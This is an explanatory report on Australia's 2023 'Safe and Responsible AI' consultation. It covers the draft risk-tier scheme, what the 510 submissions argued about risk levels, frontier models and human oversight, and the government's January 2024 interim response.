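# Australia's 2023 "Safe and Responsible AI" consultation and the government's 2024 interim response

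## The June 2023 discussion paper and its draft risk levels

On 1 June 2023, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public whether the country needed new rules for artificial intelligence. Its 42-page discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, asked 20 questions. The consultation closed on 4 August and received 510 submissions. The government published its reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, on 17 January 2024. The reply favoured mandatory duties for AI in high-risk settings and left low-risk uses largely alone.

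Both documents take a risk-based approach to regulation, in which duties increase with the harm that a use of AI could do. The operator of a surgical robot would have far more duties than the operator of a spam filter. The department included a draft scheme of this kind in the discussion paper as Attachment C and invited comment on it.

### Australian AI policy before June 2023

Australia had no law written specifically for AI in 2023, only a set of voluntary principles. CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a discussion paper from the national science agency, invited public comment until the end of May 2019. On 7 November that year, the federal government adopted an AI Ethics Framework of eight principles. Mellis and Thomas (2023) class the framework as "light touch" regulation in *An AI balancing act*, a law firm's guide to the 2023 consultation. The Department of Industry, Science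 and Resources (2023) said in its notice of the consultation that it had tested the principles with the Commonwealth Bank, NAB, Microsoft and Telstra.

The Australian Government had already sought views through *An AI Action Plan for all Australians*. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022) dealt more directly with regulating AI and automated decision-making. Comments on it closed on 22 April 2022, some weeks before Ed Husic, the minister who would release the 2023 paper, took office. A ministerial briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) dates the government's consultation on AI regulation from March 2022, so the June 2023 discussion paper mostly returned to an existing question.

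General laws already applied to AI. Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023) lists privacy, consumer, competition, copyright, corporations, online safety, discrimination, administrative and criminal law, plus contracts and torts. Some industries also had their own rules. For instance, the Therapeutic Goods Act covers software that works as a medical device. The department gave examples of these laws in use. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had breached Australian privacy law by scraping people's biometric data from the internet. The eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, could get intimate images removed, including AI-generated ones, when the person shown had not consented.

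Under much of this law, a regulator or court provides a remedy after someone has suffered a harm and complained or sued. Ex-ante regulation is instead meant to prevent the harm. ADM+S's *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), from a research centre on automated decision-making, describes it as requirements in design and development that deal with risks "before deployment". Attachment C was a draft of an ex-ante scheme, which would oblige companies to assess their systems before using them.

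Husic released the discussion paper together with the *Rapid Response Report: Generative AI*, which he had commissioned from the National Science and Technology Council and received in March. Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other media. King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Australia* reports that the council sorted the risks into three kinds: technical ones such as poor security, social ones such as harm to rights when police or hospitals use the technology, and systemic ones such as the dominance of a few transnational companies. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes the council's judgement that it was "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade".

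In *Safe and responsible AI*, the press release for the two papers, Husic called the task "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". Investment in AI was growing, but Australians were slow to adopt it, which the department attributed partly to low trust. It therefore wanted any new measures to provide adequate safeguards, especially for high-risk uses, and enough legal certainty for businesses to invest with confidence.

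### The questions and the range of measures

The department counted everything from simple rule-based algorithms to neural networks as AI, and it also covered automated decision-making that involved no AI. It used "governance" to mean voluntary mechanisms as well as law. The Australian Government excluded national security, intellectual property, purely military uses, and effects on jobs and skills, but it included technology with both military and civilian uses.

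Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023) reprints all 20 questions under the department's headings. In question 1, the department asked whether respondents agreed with the paper's definitions. Questions 2 to 4 were about gaps: which risks existing law missed, what the government could do without regulating, and how its agencies should coordinate. In question 5, the department asked what Australia could borrow from other countries.

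In the next six questions, the department asked whether government and business should face different rules, how the government could support responsible practice in its own agencies, and when a general rule works better than one written for a particular technology. It also asked where transparency would matter most and whether to make it compulsory. In Question 10, it asked whether the government should ban any high-risk applications outright, and by what criteria it would choose them. In Question 11, it asked how to raise public trust "to encourage more people to use AI", wording that treats wider use as an agreed goal.

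The department returned to bans in Question 12, asking how a ban on, for example, social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) would affect Australia's technology sector and exports. Question 13 was about conformity infrastructure, the bodies and procedures that check products against standards.

The remaining questions, 14 to 20, covered risk-based regulation. Respondents could say whether they supported it, what its limits were, whether it suited some sectors better than others, what elements it should have, and how to fit it into existing processes such as privacy assessments. The last question was whether the scheme should be voluntary or mandatory, and whether it should apply to public bodies, private bodies, developers (the organisations that build AI systems), deployers (those that put them to use), or all of them.

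The department did not commit to any of this. But seven of the paper's 20 questions were about one regulatory model, which suggested that the department favoured it. In *Calculated risk*, an article for the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, North (2023) cited that number as a reason to expect a risk-based law.

Besides asking questions, the department set out the tools a government might use, on a scale from voluntary to regulatory. Mellis and Thomas (2023) describe each one in *An AI balancing act*, the second part of their guide. The tools near the voluntary end are public education, policies for the government's own use of AI, and codes of conduct that an industry writes for itself. Those at the regulatory end are outright bans and legislation, either a new AI act or amendments to existing acts.

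Many of the tools could be either voluntary or mandatory. A technical standard is voluntary until a statute requires it, and an industry code becomes "co-regulation" once legislation attaches penalties to it. The United Kingdom was then planning for regulators to apply a set of principles without a statute at first, though the principles might acquire legal force later. Mellis and Thomas write that, from a lawyer's perspective, legislation gives certainty about duties and penalties but is slow to change and may deter overseas developers. The department shared the last concern. Australia is "a relatively small, open economy", it wrote in a passage quoted by iTnews, and much of its AI comes from abroad, so rules that differed from those of its trading partners could cut it off from products.

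### Attachment C

The department called Attachment C a "possible draft". It modelled the scheme on existing ones overseas, chiefly the European Union's proposed AI Act. It gave three reasons for the scheme: duties could vary with the context in which an organisation used a system, low-risk uses would avoid heavy obligations, and high-risk uses could still go ahead where somebody could justify and explain the risk.

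The risk level depends on how severe the impact is and how reversible it is. The table combines the accounts of King & Wood Mallesons, Mellis and Thomas, and Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023).

| Level | Impact | The department's examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor; limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, computer chess, shopping recommendations, chatbots that steer customers to a service | Basic self-assessment, general explanation, user training, internal monitoring and records |
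| Medium | High; ongoing and difficult to reverse | Credit checks on loan applicants, chatbots that direct people to emergency services, generative AI that assesses students and teachers, tools for hiring and evaluating employees | Comprehensive self-assessment, plain-language notices, meaningful points of human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring and records |
| High | Very high; systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, safety components in cars, self-driving cars that make decisions in real time | Assessment with peer review by outside experts, published explanations, external audits, further risk management |

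The labels are milder than their definitions. For example, the department described the impact of a "medium" use as high and difficult to reverse. The definitions also do not clearly cover some combinations, such as a harm that is severe but brief.

The duties have six elements. The first is an impact assessment, in which an organisation works out how its system could affect people. The organisation does this assessment itself at low and medium risk, more thoroughly at medium. Independent experts review the assessment if the risk is high.

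The second element was notices, which tell people that an organisation is using AI in a way that may materially affect them. At medium risk, the notices had to be in plain language. North pointed out that how demanding this duty was would depend on how a law defined "use of AI" and "materially affect". A narrow definition might cover only fully automated decisions, while a broad one would cover any decision that a machine had helped with.

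The third element is the "human in the loop", a person who can step in before the system's output takes effect. The draft would require more human involvement for more complex and riskier decisions, up to human sign-off for certain high-risk ones. The department acknowledged that this might be too burdensome where a system makes large numbers of decisions, which is often why organisations buy such systems, but it proposed no solution.

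Explanations describe how the system reaches its results, for users, experts and regulators. A general explanation was enough at low risk, but at high risk the organisation had to publish one. North doubted whether true explanations were technically possible for more advanced kinds of machine learning.

Users of a low-risk system would receive training, which would be repeated regularly at medium risk. The department also suggested a requirement to name the employees responsible for overseeing the AI. The sixth element, monitoring and documentation, would involve internal checks at low risk, more frequent internal checks at medium risk, and external audits at high risk.

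### A hiring tool under the draft

The draft put hiring tools at medium risk. A retailer that bought software to rank job applicants by their résumés and pass only the top fifth to a recruiter would first write a comprehensive assessment of it, presumably covering whether the rankings disadvantaged women or older applicants. It would have to tell applicants in plain language that an AI was ranking them. A person would need a meaningful part in the process, and a recruiter who never saw the bottom four-fifths would hardly meet that requirement. The retailer would also train staff on the tool repeatedly, check its results often and keep records.

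The retailer carries out all of those duties internally. If the department had put hiring tools one level higher, outside experts would have reviewed the assessment, the public could have read an explanation of how the software ranks people, and an external auditor would have checked its results. For a rejected applicant, this outside scrutiny is the main difference between the two levels. Discrimination law would apply either way, but an applicant must suspect that something went wrong before using it, and a published explanation or an audit gives far better grounds for suspicion than a file in the retailer's personnel office.

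The European Union's AI Act, still a proposal in June 2023, classified the same software differently, using a list of fields rather than a test of severity. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and Process Mining* (2021) notes that human resources was on the high-risk list, along with education, policing and the courts. According to *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), high-risk systems had to meet strict obligations before they could go on the market, including a risk management system, adequate testing, and technical documents that set out the system's purpose and key design choices.

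Part of this disagreement is only about words, since Australia's "medium" already meant high impact, but the rest is substantive. The European duties applied before sale, so they covered the company that built the software, which has the training data and knows the design. The Australian draft left open whether the builder or the retailer would carry the duties (part of question 20), and a retailer alone can say little about how a product it bought was trained.

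The department's own test could also support a "high" rating for hiring tools. If one employer uses a faulty tool, an applicant may lose one job. If most large employers license the same tool, the fault may shut that applicant out of a whole line of work, and the impact begins to look "systemic", the draft's word for high risk. Sidley saw a similar problem with customer-service chatbots, which the draft rated low-risk but which could be high-risk in a medical setting where they dealt with vulnerable people. The same software could therefore fall into different risk levels depending on where it was used, and under self-assessment the organisation that would bear the heavier duties would often be the first to judge which level applied.

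### No banned uses, and no answer for general-purpose models

The draft's highest level was high risk. The European proposal added a level above that, "unacceptable" risk, for uses it banned, such as social scoring by governments. North counted this as a key difference between the two schemes. Under Attachment C, any use could go ahead if the organisation met the duties for the use's risk level. Questions 10 and 12 show that the department had not ruled out bans, but it left them outside the scheme and offered no test of its own for what to prohibit.

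Attachment C assigned risk levels to uses of AI, which made it harder to apply to general-purpose models. These models have many uses, and they include large language models, which generate text, and multimodal foundation models, which also handle images or sound. One language model can draft a shop's emails, rank its job applicants and answer a caller who needs an ambulance, which would put it at both the low and medium levels. Its developer may not know about any of these uses, and the shop cannot inspect the model.

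A law could make the developer responsible for the model itself, make each deployer responsible for its own use of the model, or divide the duties between them. North warned that careless drafting would lead companies to duplicate one another's compliance work or follow inconsistent rules, because so many products are built on the same few models. In question 19, the department asked how a risk-based approach "might" apply to such models, but it proposed no answer. The question did not single out frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time.

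## What the 510 submissions asked for

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first asked for submissions by 26 July 2023, then moved the deadline to 4 August. It received 510 submissions, some of them private, and its *Published responses* page lists 448 as public. People writing in a personal capacity were the largest single group, making about 20% of the submissions, or roughly a hundred. The others included companies, industry bodies, universities, advocacy groups, law firms, health organisations and government agencies. The department says officials also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

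The submissions are good evidence of what the arguments were and who made them, but the number that made an argument is a poor guide to how many Australians believed it. Respondents chose themselves, some had help, and some organisations overlapped. Good Ancestors, a policy group concerned with catastrophic risks, ran workshops across Australia and online where it gave people evidence and helped them draft their submissions. Kimberlee Weatherall, who led the submission from the research centre ADM+S, also contributed to the Gradient Institute's, and the two submissions refer readers to each other. A survey is a better guide to public opinion. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023) cites one by the University of Queensland and KPMG in which only 35% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate.

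### The government's summary

The Australian Government reported in its interim response that almost all submitters wanted it to act on the harms of AI. They broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems that could cause harm, and that low-risk uses, such as screening parcels, should not face onerous duties.

Submitters disagreed about the form regulation should take. Industry groups preferred strengthening existing laws through amendments or guidance from regulators. Consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws, or an AI Act like those the European Union, Canada and South Korea were pursuing.

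The government mostly wrote "many" or "some" instead of giving counts, so readers cannot tell how broad the agreement was. It also reported a "consensus" in favour of a risk-based approach, although the Gradient Institute clearly did not share this view. HSF Kramer, a law firm that made a submission and reviewed a sample of the published ones, wrote more cautiously that there "appeared to be general support".

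### Whether risk levels work

The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, objected in its submission to the basic design of the department's draft, which set fixed duties for each risk level (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*). It argued that risk has more than one dimension. A system may be very likely to discriminate unfairly but unlikely to spread misinformation, and a single level hides the difference. It also argued that each safeguard works only against particular risks in particular settings, so a list of safeguards chosen by level will miss some risks and impose useless costs elsewhere.

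Other technologies can also cause many of these harms. A separate AI regime would therefore duplicate existing rules, and a developer might escape it by modifying a product until it no longer met the legal definition of AI. McCalman and colleagues wanted each sector's existing regulators, along with privacy, discrimination and consumer law, to deal with uses of AI, and a new body of experts to help those regulators.

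The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, accepted a risk-based approach but gave examples of costs it considered useless. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), it asked why the draft would require training for people playing chess against a computer, and what harm training people about spam filters would prevent.

ADM+S gave the approach qualified support. In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Cellard and colleagues (2023) argued that it is worth requiring firms to reduce risks at the design stage because AI can do harm so quickly and on such a scale. They noted that the European proposal uses "risk" in two ways. It first sorts uses into categories, then requires a firm with a high-risk system to identify that system's own risks and choose measures against them. This partly answers Gradient,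 since the category can determine how much care a firm must take while the safeguards still fit the application, but it does not address duplicated rules. CSIRO also disagreed with Gradient and, according to HSF Kramer, considered a risk-based approach particularly good at handling unexpected events.

Weatherall and colleagues were more worried about who would classify each system, since the organisation that knows it best may gain from a low rating. The draft's definitions would make a low rating easy to defend in some serious cases. For example, if a system wrongly stops a welfare payment, the harm looks reversible because the agency can restore the money, but the recipient may have become homeless in the meantime.

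Two advocacy groups did not want companies to have the final say on how risky their AI systems were. Reset.Tech Australia, in *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023), wanted regulators or legislators to write the risk criteria and some uses always to count as high risk, including AI built on data of questionable origin. The Consumer Policy Research Centre, in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), would let a business propose its own rating, but a regulator would have to confirm it and could change it later.

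Weatherall and colleagues used exams to show that categories set by government can be too broad. Software that assigns grades automatically deserves close scrutiny, but other software used in processing the results may not, and a rule for the whole field would burden both. They suggested that regulations name certain uses as "higher risk by default" but let an organisation claim a lower rating if it wrote an assessment to justify it and kept that assessment for a possible audit. This seems the most workable of the proposals, because the organisation that knows the system still does the analysis but has to justify a lower rating. It would need a regulator with the time and skill to read the assessments.

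Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI all supported a risk-based approach, HSF Kramer reports. The draft's definitions left out the likelihood of harm, and Google wanted regulation to consider it along with severity. Government Career's *Google suggests regulations*, a news report on the company's submission, says that Google wanted the deploying organisation to be responsible for validating a system, and did not want organisations to answer for other people's misuse of their technology. But a developer gives up little by supporting duties that fall on its customers. Weatherall and colleagues argued that responsibility cannot rest only with the last company in the supply chain, especially if another company is better placed to deal with the risk.

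### Voluntary or mandatory rules

The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, in *Response to the 'Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia'* (2023), assessed each of the department's regulatory options. It supported voluntary principles and technical standards, and was willing to explore a voluntary register of AI systems. It considered certification and accreditation inappropriate for now, and did not support new AI laws or prohibitions "at this stage".

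Part of the Chamber's reasoning was that AI was changing quickly and a country that legislated early might end up out of step with its trading partners. It left room for guardrails where identified risks and consultation with industry justified them. It also said its members had raised no specific concerns about existing regulation beyond those already covered by recent or current reviews. That is weak evidence that the law was adequate, because businesses are more likely to notice a rule that is hard to follow than a harm that no rule prevents.

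The Business Council of Australia thought the main gap was guidance on how existing laws applied to AI, and it wanted regulators to write this urgently with industry and academics. It thought a single AI Act would fit badly because sectors use AI so differently, and it blamed the European Union's data protection law for reducing innovation and jobs, especially at smaller firms. If the government did regulate, the Council suggested that it start by encouraging companies to disclose how they govern their own AI, on the model of modern slavery reporting. The Australian Institute of Company Directors also wanted the government to review and update existing law before considering new AI laws.

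Reset.Tech Australia's submission cited two cases from Australian internet regulation. In the first, technology companies drafted online safety codes under co-regulation, and the eSafety Commissioner sent the drafts back as inadequate. The Commissioner accepted six on the second attempt, rejected two permanently and began writing replacements. The second case was a voluntary code on misinformation that only eight platforms had signed. Telegram and BitChute, both known channels for misinformation, had not signed it. Reset.Tech also cited a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults, in which 21% trusted the social media industry to write its own codes.

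These cases are about social media, and in the first the regulator used its power to refuse what the industry wrote. They are better evidence against letting companies draft their own duties than against a voluntary technical standard, one of the things the Chamber wanted. Reset.Tech's reply on cost applies more directly to AI. It disputes business groups' assumption that self-regulation is the lighter burden, because writing a code takes legal and policy skills that small companies often lack, so they rely on the large international platforms to write it.

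The Consumer Policy Research Centre gave an example that tests the Business Council's claim about existing law. A hypothetical supermarket uses AI to set a different price for each customer, based on their use of its website and purchased data about their other online activity. People on very low incomes who do not shop online elsewhere pay more for essentials. Consumer law applied to the supermarket, but the Centre said nothing in it made this practice illegal. It wanted a ban on unfair trading and a general duty to make products safe before selling them. It doubted that product-by-product standards could keep up with AI. Mandatory standards for button batteries took effect only in 2022, although the danger to young children had been known for more than a decade.

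Both changes would cover all technology. The Centre thought that AI-specific rules without them would confuse consumers and burden businesses, though it also wanted a few such rules, including compulsory labels where a business uses AI. The Business Council of Australia expected people to ignore these labels, as they ignore cookie banners, and said that a flawed decision is equally flawed whether a person or a machine made it. The Centre argued that people cannot challenge what they do not know about, but conceded that a label is useful in practice only to someone with a real choice of product.

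The government's division between industry and everyone else is therefore only roughly right. The Consumer Policy Research Centre and the Gradient Institute wanted to begin with general or sectoral law, as did DP-REG (2023), a forum of four digital regulators, which supported using or strengthening existing frameworks. The Law Council of Australia's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* calls for more than a voluntary code, with targeted new legislation where necessary, but opposes a comprehensive AI Act.

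Davis and colleagues, from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted an AI Act. They argued that government and industry had relied too much on ethical guidance, which had done little to change behaviour. They still preferred laws that apply to all technologies as the default. They proposed an act that would be framework legislation rather than a copy of the European text, with an AI Commissioner to advise government and regulators.

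Weatherall and colleagues argued that mandatory duties would not be enough by themselves. A firm that must identify and reduce a risk also needs to face consequences if it fails and someone gets hurt. In Australia, unlike in similar countries, some harms from AI had no legal remedy, and regulators were short of resources. An Australian copy of the European scheme might achieve less than the original because it would lack the surrounding laws.

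### Frontier models

McCalman and colleagues thought the department had overlooked a separate danger in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A face recognition system does one task, so regulators can deal with its risks in the settings where people use it. A frontier model gains abilities that nobody designed as developers train it with more computing power. Developers cannot predict these abilities and may not find them before release, and a user might later bring one out with the right prompt. Some of these abilities could be dangerous, and the submission cited early research on models helping with chemical weapons, pandemic agents and cyberattacks.

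The submission called for governments to regulate the development of frontier models as well as their use. Developers would have to show that a model posed no danger to public safety before releasing it, as drug companies must for a medicine. The submission proposed global safety standards, ways to verify that developers met them, and national enforcement, possibly through licences. It said Australia could invest in the standards and sponsor a resolution at the UN General Assembly.

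Good Ancestors also worried that the government might disregard catastrophic risks "in pursuit of economic benefit". It asked for an Australian laboratory to assess and build safe models, funding for safety research, and laws to hold people accountable for harm AI causes. *Submission to government* (2023), by an individual who worked with the group AI Safety Melbourne, adds that the department never defined "safe and responsible AI".

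ADM+S was less confident that regulators could deal with the danger during development. Weatherall and colleagues agreed that even experts could not predict everything these models would do, but added that some risks become foreseeable only once somebody puts a model to a particular use. A low-risk use may also become high-risk when the model improves. No company in the supply chain would have enough information to manage all these risks, so ADM+S wanted a way to collect reports of harm from a model's users and pass them to whoever could act. The two proposals are compatible. Tests before release could catch the abilities that developers know to look for, and user reports could catch some of the others, though only after something has gone wrong. That would be too late for an ability that could help start a pandemic, which is a good reason to want Gradient's controls as well.

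According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI also recommended registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, with voluntary commitments until governments had a framework ready. Gradient already counted an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as a frontier model, so the two may have wanted licensing to start with different models. Licensing can protect the companies that already have a licence. McCalman and colleagues warned that rules for frontier models must not help the leading laboratories entrench their position, and ADM+S worried about a few companies controlling access to knowledge, but neither explained how a licensing scheme could avoid this.

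### Whether human oversight helps

Google supported the draft's proposal to have a "human in the loop" for high-risk uses. Weatherall and colleagues thought that such a person was often "more a symbol of good governance" than a safeguard shown to work. Research going back to the 1980s shows that monitoring gets harder as the automated task gets more complex. In some settings, waiting for a human is dangerous, as when a spacecraft must dodge debris before an instruction can arrive from Earth. The Business Council of Australia similarly argued that a rule that in effect requires a human driver in self-driving cars is "self-defeating". Mining companies often use driverless vehicles to keep workers out of dangerous places.

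Having a human make the final decision can also hide a fault in the software. Suppose that software gives each welfare recipient a fraud score and an official then decides what to do. A court or tribunal can review the official's decision, so scrutiny falls on that decision and may miss the score that shaped it. The law can make this worse, because the Federal Court held in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) that a decision requires a human mental process. Weatherall and colleagues argued that this lets an authority disown what its computer told someone by saying that nobody made a decision.

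They applied the same reasoning to Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. The royal commission on the scheme traced its failure to a policy that made recipients disprove their debts. Critics often blame the absence of a human decision-maker, but a human official would have carried out the same policy.

Davis and colleagues drew a more constructive conclusion from the same scandal. They argued that people shape a system long before it produces a result, when they choose the problem, approve the purchase and decide where the software fits into the organisation's work. In their example, a judge deciding on bail sees a computer's estimate of the likelihood of reoffending. The judge is a human in the loop, but the risk also depends on how far the estimate sways the judge and on the developer's choices of data and design. They therefore wanted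 checks on everyone responsible for the result. The Australian Government listed human-in-the-loop requirements among the accountability measures proposed in submissions, but its summary left out the objection that such oversight can conceal faults.

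## The January 2024 interim response

Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, released the interim response in Canberra on 17 January 2024. The government's case for regulation was partly economic, citing McKinsey research that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to Australia's GDP (The Guardian, *Australia May Require Tech Companies to Label AI-Generated Content Like ChatGPT*, 2024). The government also repeated the discussion paper's point that low public trust was slowing adoption, calling this distrust "a handbrake on business adoption" (quoted in Campbell, *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response*, 2024).

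### Findings and principles

The Australian Government concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that it had more work to do on how the law responds afterwards. It also concluded that the speed and scale of AI make harms worse and some of them irreversible, which might justify rules written specifically for AI. For example, a court cannot undo a death caused by a self-driving car. Many other uses of AI needed no regulation, such as monitoring biodiversity or automating a company's internal processes.

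The government drew these conclusions from an initial analysis of the submissions, work within its own agencies, and international talks such as Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its evidence about particular laws came mostly from submitters, who had named at least ten areas of law that might need updating or clarifying. The uncertainties included whether someone who makes a deepfake could be liable for misleading conduct under consumer law, and what remedies copyright law offers when a developer trains a model on creative work.

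The government adopted five principles for its next steps:

- Risk-based approach: the obligations of developers and deployers would depend on the level of risk.
- Balanced and proportionate: the government would avoid unnecessary burdens, and weigh innovation and competition against privacy, security and safety.
- Collaborative and transparent: it would work openly with experts and the public, and make rights and duties easy to understand.
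- A trusted international partner: Australia would act consistently with the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety that countries signed at the British summit.
- Community first: the government would put people's needs, abilities and social circumstances at the centre of its rules.

Most of these are too general to rule much out. The commitment to a risk-based approach did settle one dispute from the consultation, where the Gradient Institute had opposed that approach. The government listed several objections to it, including that companies assessing themselves will underestimate risk, but responded only that the categories and safeguards needed further work.

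### Testing, transparency and accountability

The government said it would consult on guardrails for testing, transparency and accountability. It gave examples of what each might include but did not draft any duties.

Under the testing proposals, companies could have to test their systems before and after release, and let independent experts test them too. The government also suggested ongoing audits, performance monitoring, sharing good safety practice, and reporting security vulnerabilities. Under the transparency proposals, people would know when they were dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. Companies would report publicly on their systems' abilities, limits, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and training data.

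The government gave only two examples of accountability: designating people to be responsible for AI safety, and requiring training for developers and deployers in certain settings. Husic's press release for the response, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, added "possible forms of certification". None of these measures would make a company answerable to a person its system had harmed.

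These examples differ from the duties in Attachment C, the discussion paper's draft scheme. They include testing before release, which was not among the draft's six elements and could catch faults that an assessment on paper would miss. But they leave out a human in the loop, which the draft had required and some submitters had wanted, and licences for high-risk development, which submissions had also proposed. The government wrote that its guardrails "could include" these examples, so it had not ruled out others.

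The interim response discussed frontier and general-purpose models separately, noting that Australian businesses can build overseas models into their own products. It recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" for developing, deploying and using these models, and planned to work with other countries on testing them. But the mandatory guardrails in its formal list of actions were for organisations developing or deploying AI "in high-risk settings", and no action dealt with Australian duties for frontier developers. A hospital that used an American model to help diagnose patients would presumably be in a high-risk setting, but the model's developer might not be. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies in November 2026.

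### Actions in four streams

The table separates what the Australian Government had decided to do from what it would only consider.

| Stream | Decided or already under way | To be considered |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | A voluntary AI Safety Standard; talks with industry on voluntary labelling and watermarking; a temporary expert group | Mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings; possibly a permanent advisory body |
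| Strengthening existing laws | Reforms and reviews covering privacy, online safety, misinformation, consumer law, copyright and automated vehicles | Submitters' suggestions for further changes |
| International work | The Bletchley commitments, including a report on the science of frontier AI; continued talks with other countries | Ways to involve more Australian experts in setting technical standards; support for responsible AI in the region |
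| Maximising benefits | A$75.7 million in the 2023–24 Budget | Further support for AI, including the need for an AI Investment Plan |

Businesses had told the government that they struggled to navigate the many existing principles and frameworks for responsible AI. The National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption, would therefore work with industry to combine them into one practical guide, the AI Safety Standard. When a journalist asked at the release why the standard would be voluntary, Husic replied that it could deal quickly with lower-risk uses, while mandatory guardrails would set "the red lines that you cannot cross" (*Press conference on action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*).

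The labelling plan was weak compared with the minister's worries. Husic told reporters that his biggest concern about generative AI was "not that robots take over but that disinformation does". Yet the government would discuss only voluntary labels, and only in high-risk settings. Disinformation spreads through ordinary social media posts, and the people who make it have little reason to label it. Labels can take the form of watermarks, which are signals in AI-generated content that let people or software recognise its source. King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* adds that watermarking was still technically imperfect, especially for text. Husic said the government would make labels mandatory if it had to, and it was also preparing a separate law to give the communications regulator powers over misinformation.

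The temporary expert group would advise on options for guardrails. Many submitters had wanted a permanent body, which the government said "may be considered in future". The Conversation's *Australia Plans to Regulate High-Risk AI* (2024) asks how organisations would anticipate the risks of new systems, and of new uses for old ones, once the group had finished its work.

Most of the work on existing laws had begun before the response. For example, the government had agreed in principle that businesses should assess the privacy risks of an activity when those risks are high, as its own agencies already had to do. Businesses would have to do this before starting the activity, whether or not they used AI. The attorney-general had also announced a reference group on copyright and AI in December 2023, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government releases interim report on safe and responsible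 AI* (2024).

Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of CSIRO, would join the panel overseeing the report on frontier AI. Australia had also agreed with other governments and companies to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society. Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes to support this testing, but the Australian Government did not promise one of its own.

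The A$75.7 million was already in the May 2023 budget, before the consultation opened. It included A$17 million for centres to help smaller businesses use AI, A$21.6 million to expand the National AI Centre's work, and A$34.5 million to train graduates.

### "What" or "whether"

The government described its immediate focus in two ways. In the summary at the front of the response, it said it would consider "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate, and how best to implement them", which assumes that some are appropriate. In the fuller account later on, it said it would consider "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate", and turn to implementation only "if they are".

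The formal action fits the more cautious version. The government would consult on "the case for and the form of" mandatory guardrails, which suggests it had not yet accepted the case for them.

In the summary, the government says existing laws "likely" do not adequately prevent harm. It omits "likely" when it repeats the finding later, though it is more cautious there about the solution. This may only mean that different people drafted the two passages, but it let readers quote the government as either more or less decided.

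The interim response also left open whether to amend existing laws or pass a new Act, the choice that had divided submitters. Lindsay, in *Staying AI safe*, thought the government was not following the European Union in passing a dedicated Act, and that it preferred to strengthen existing laws where possible. Evans (2024), in the ABC News report *Risky AI Tools to Operate Under Mandatory Safeguards*, wrote that the government remained open to a European-style Act. The response's text supports Evans, although all the legal reforms already under way were to general or sectoral law.

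The government's written commitment was to consult on mandatory guardrails, so it could have decided against them and left the law unchanged without breaking that commitment. Two weeks later, Stephen Jones, the assistant treasurer, said in Treasury's *Address to the UTS Shaping our Future Symposium, Sydney* (2024) that the government, after a cabinet discussion, had "committed to consider" a guardrail. He expected some need for rules specific to AI but preferred, as a general principle, to "regulate activity, not technology". Australia's entry in the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, describes further work on options "rather than move immediately to legislative approaches". A later briefing from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources also used the word "consider".

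The Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary* said that the government met the commitment in September 2024 by opening a second consultation, on a paper proposing mandatory guardrails.

Some commentators read the January response as a firmer promise than its text made. Evans reported that the government "will legislate mandatory rules for the riskiest AI technologies". King & Wood Mallesons told clients that the government "will seek to regulate AI" in high-risk settings, though it noted that the details were missing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) kept closer to the text and wrote that the government would "consult on the case" for a new framework. Husic encouraged the stronger reading when he told reporters at a press conference that mandatory guardrails "will be announced this year", a political promise that the written response did not contain.

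### The missing definition of high risk

Companies could not yet tell whether the guardrails would apply to them, because the government had not defined "high-risk". It repeated the discussion paper's description of impacts that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual" and said the definition needed more work. That work would cover risks to individual safety, individual rights and national security, although the department had excluded national security from the consultation.

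The Guardian quotes the government's concern about high-risk systems, such as those that predict "a person's likelihood of recidivism, suitability for a job", or that enable a self-driving vehicle. Attachment C had put hiring tools at medium risk, so treating them as high risk was a significant change for anyone who sold or used them. The government now wrote about high-risk and low-risk uses and set out no duties for a level in between. King & Wood Mallesons expected the guardrails to cover at least the three examples.

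At the press conference, Husic named self-driving vehicles and software that helps decide whom to hire or fire. He also cited the British Post Office scandal as a case of AI leading to dismissals. But the Post Office's software was a conventional accounting system, which a law that applied only to AI might not have covered.

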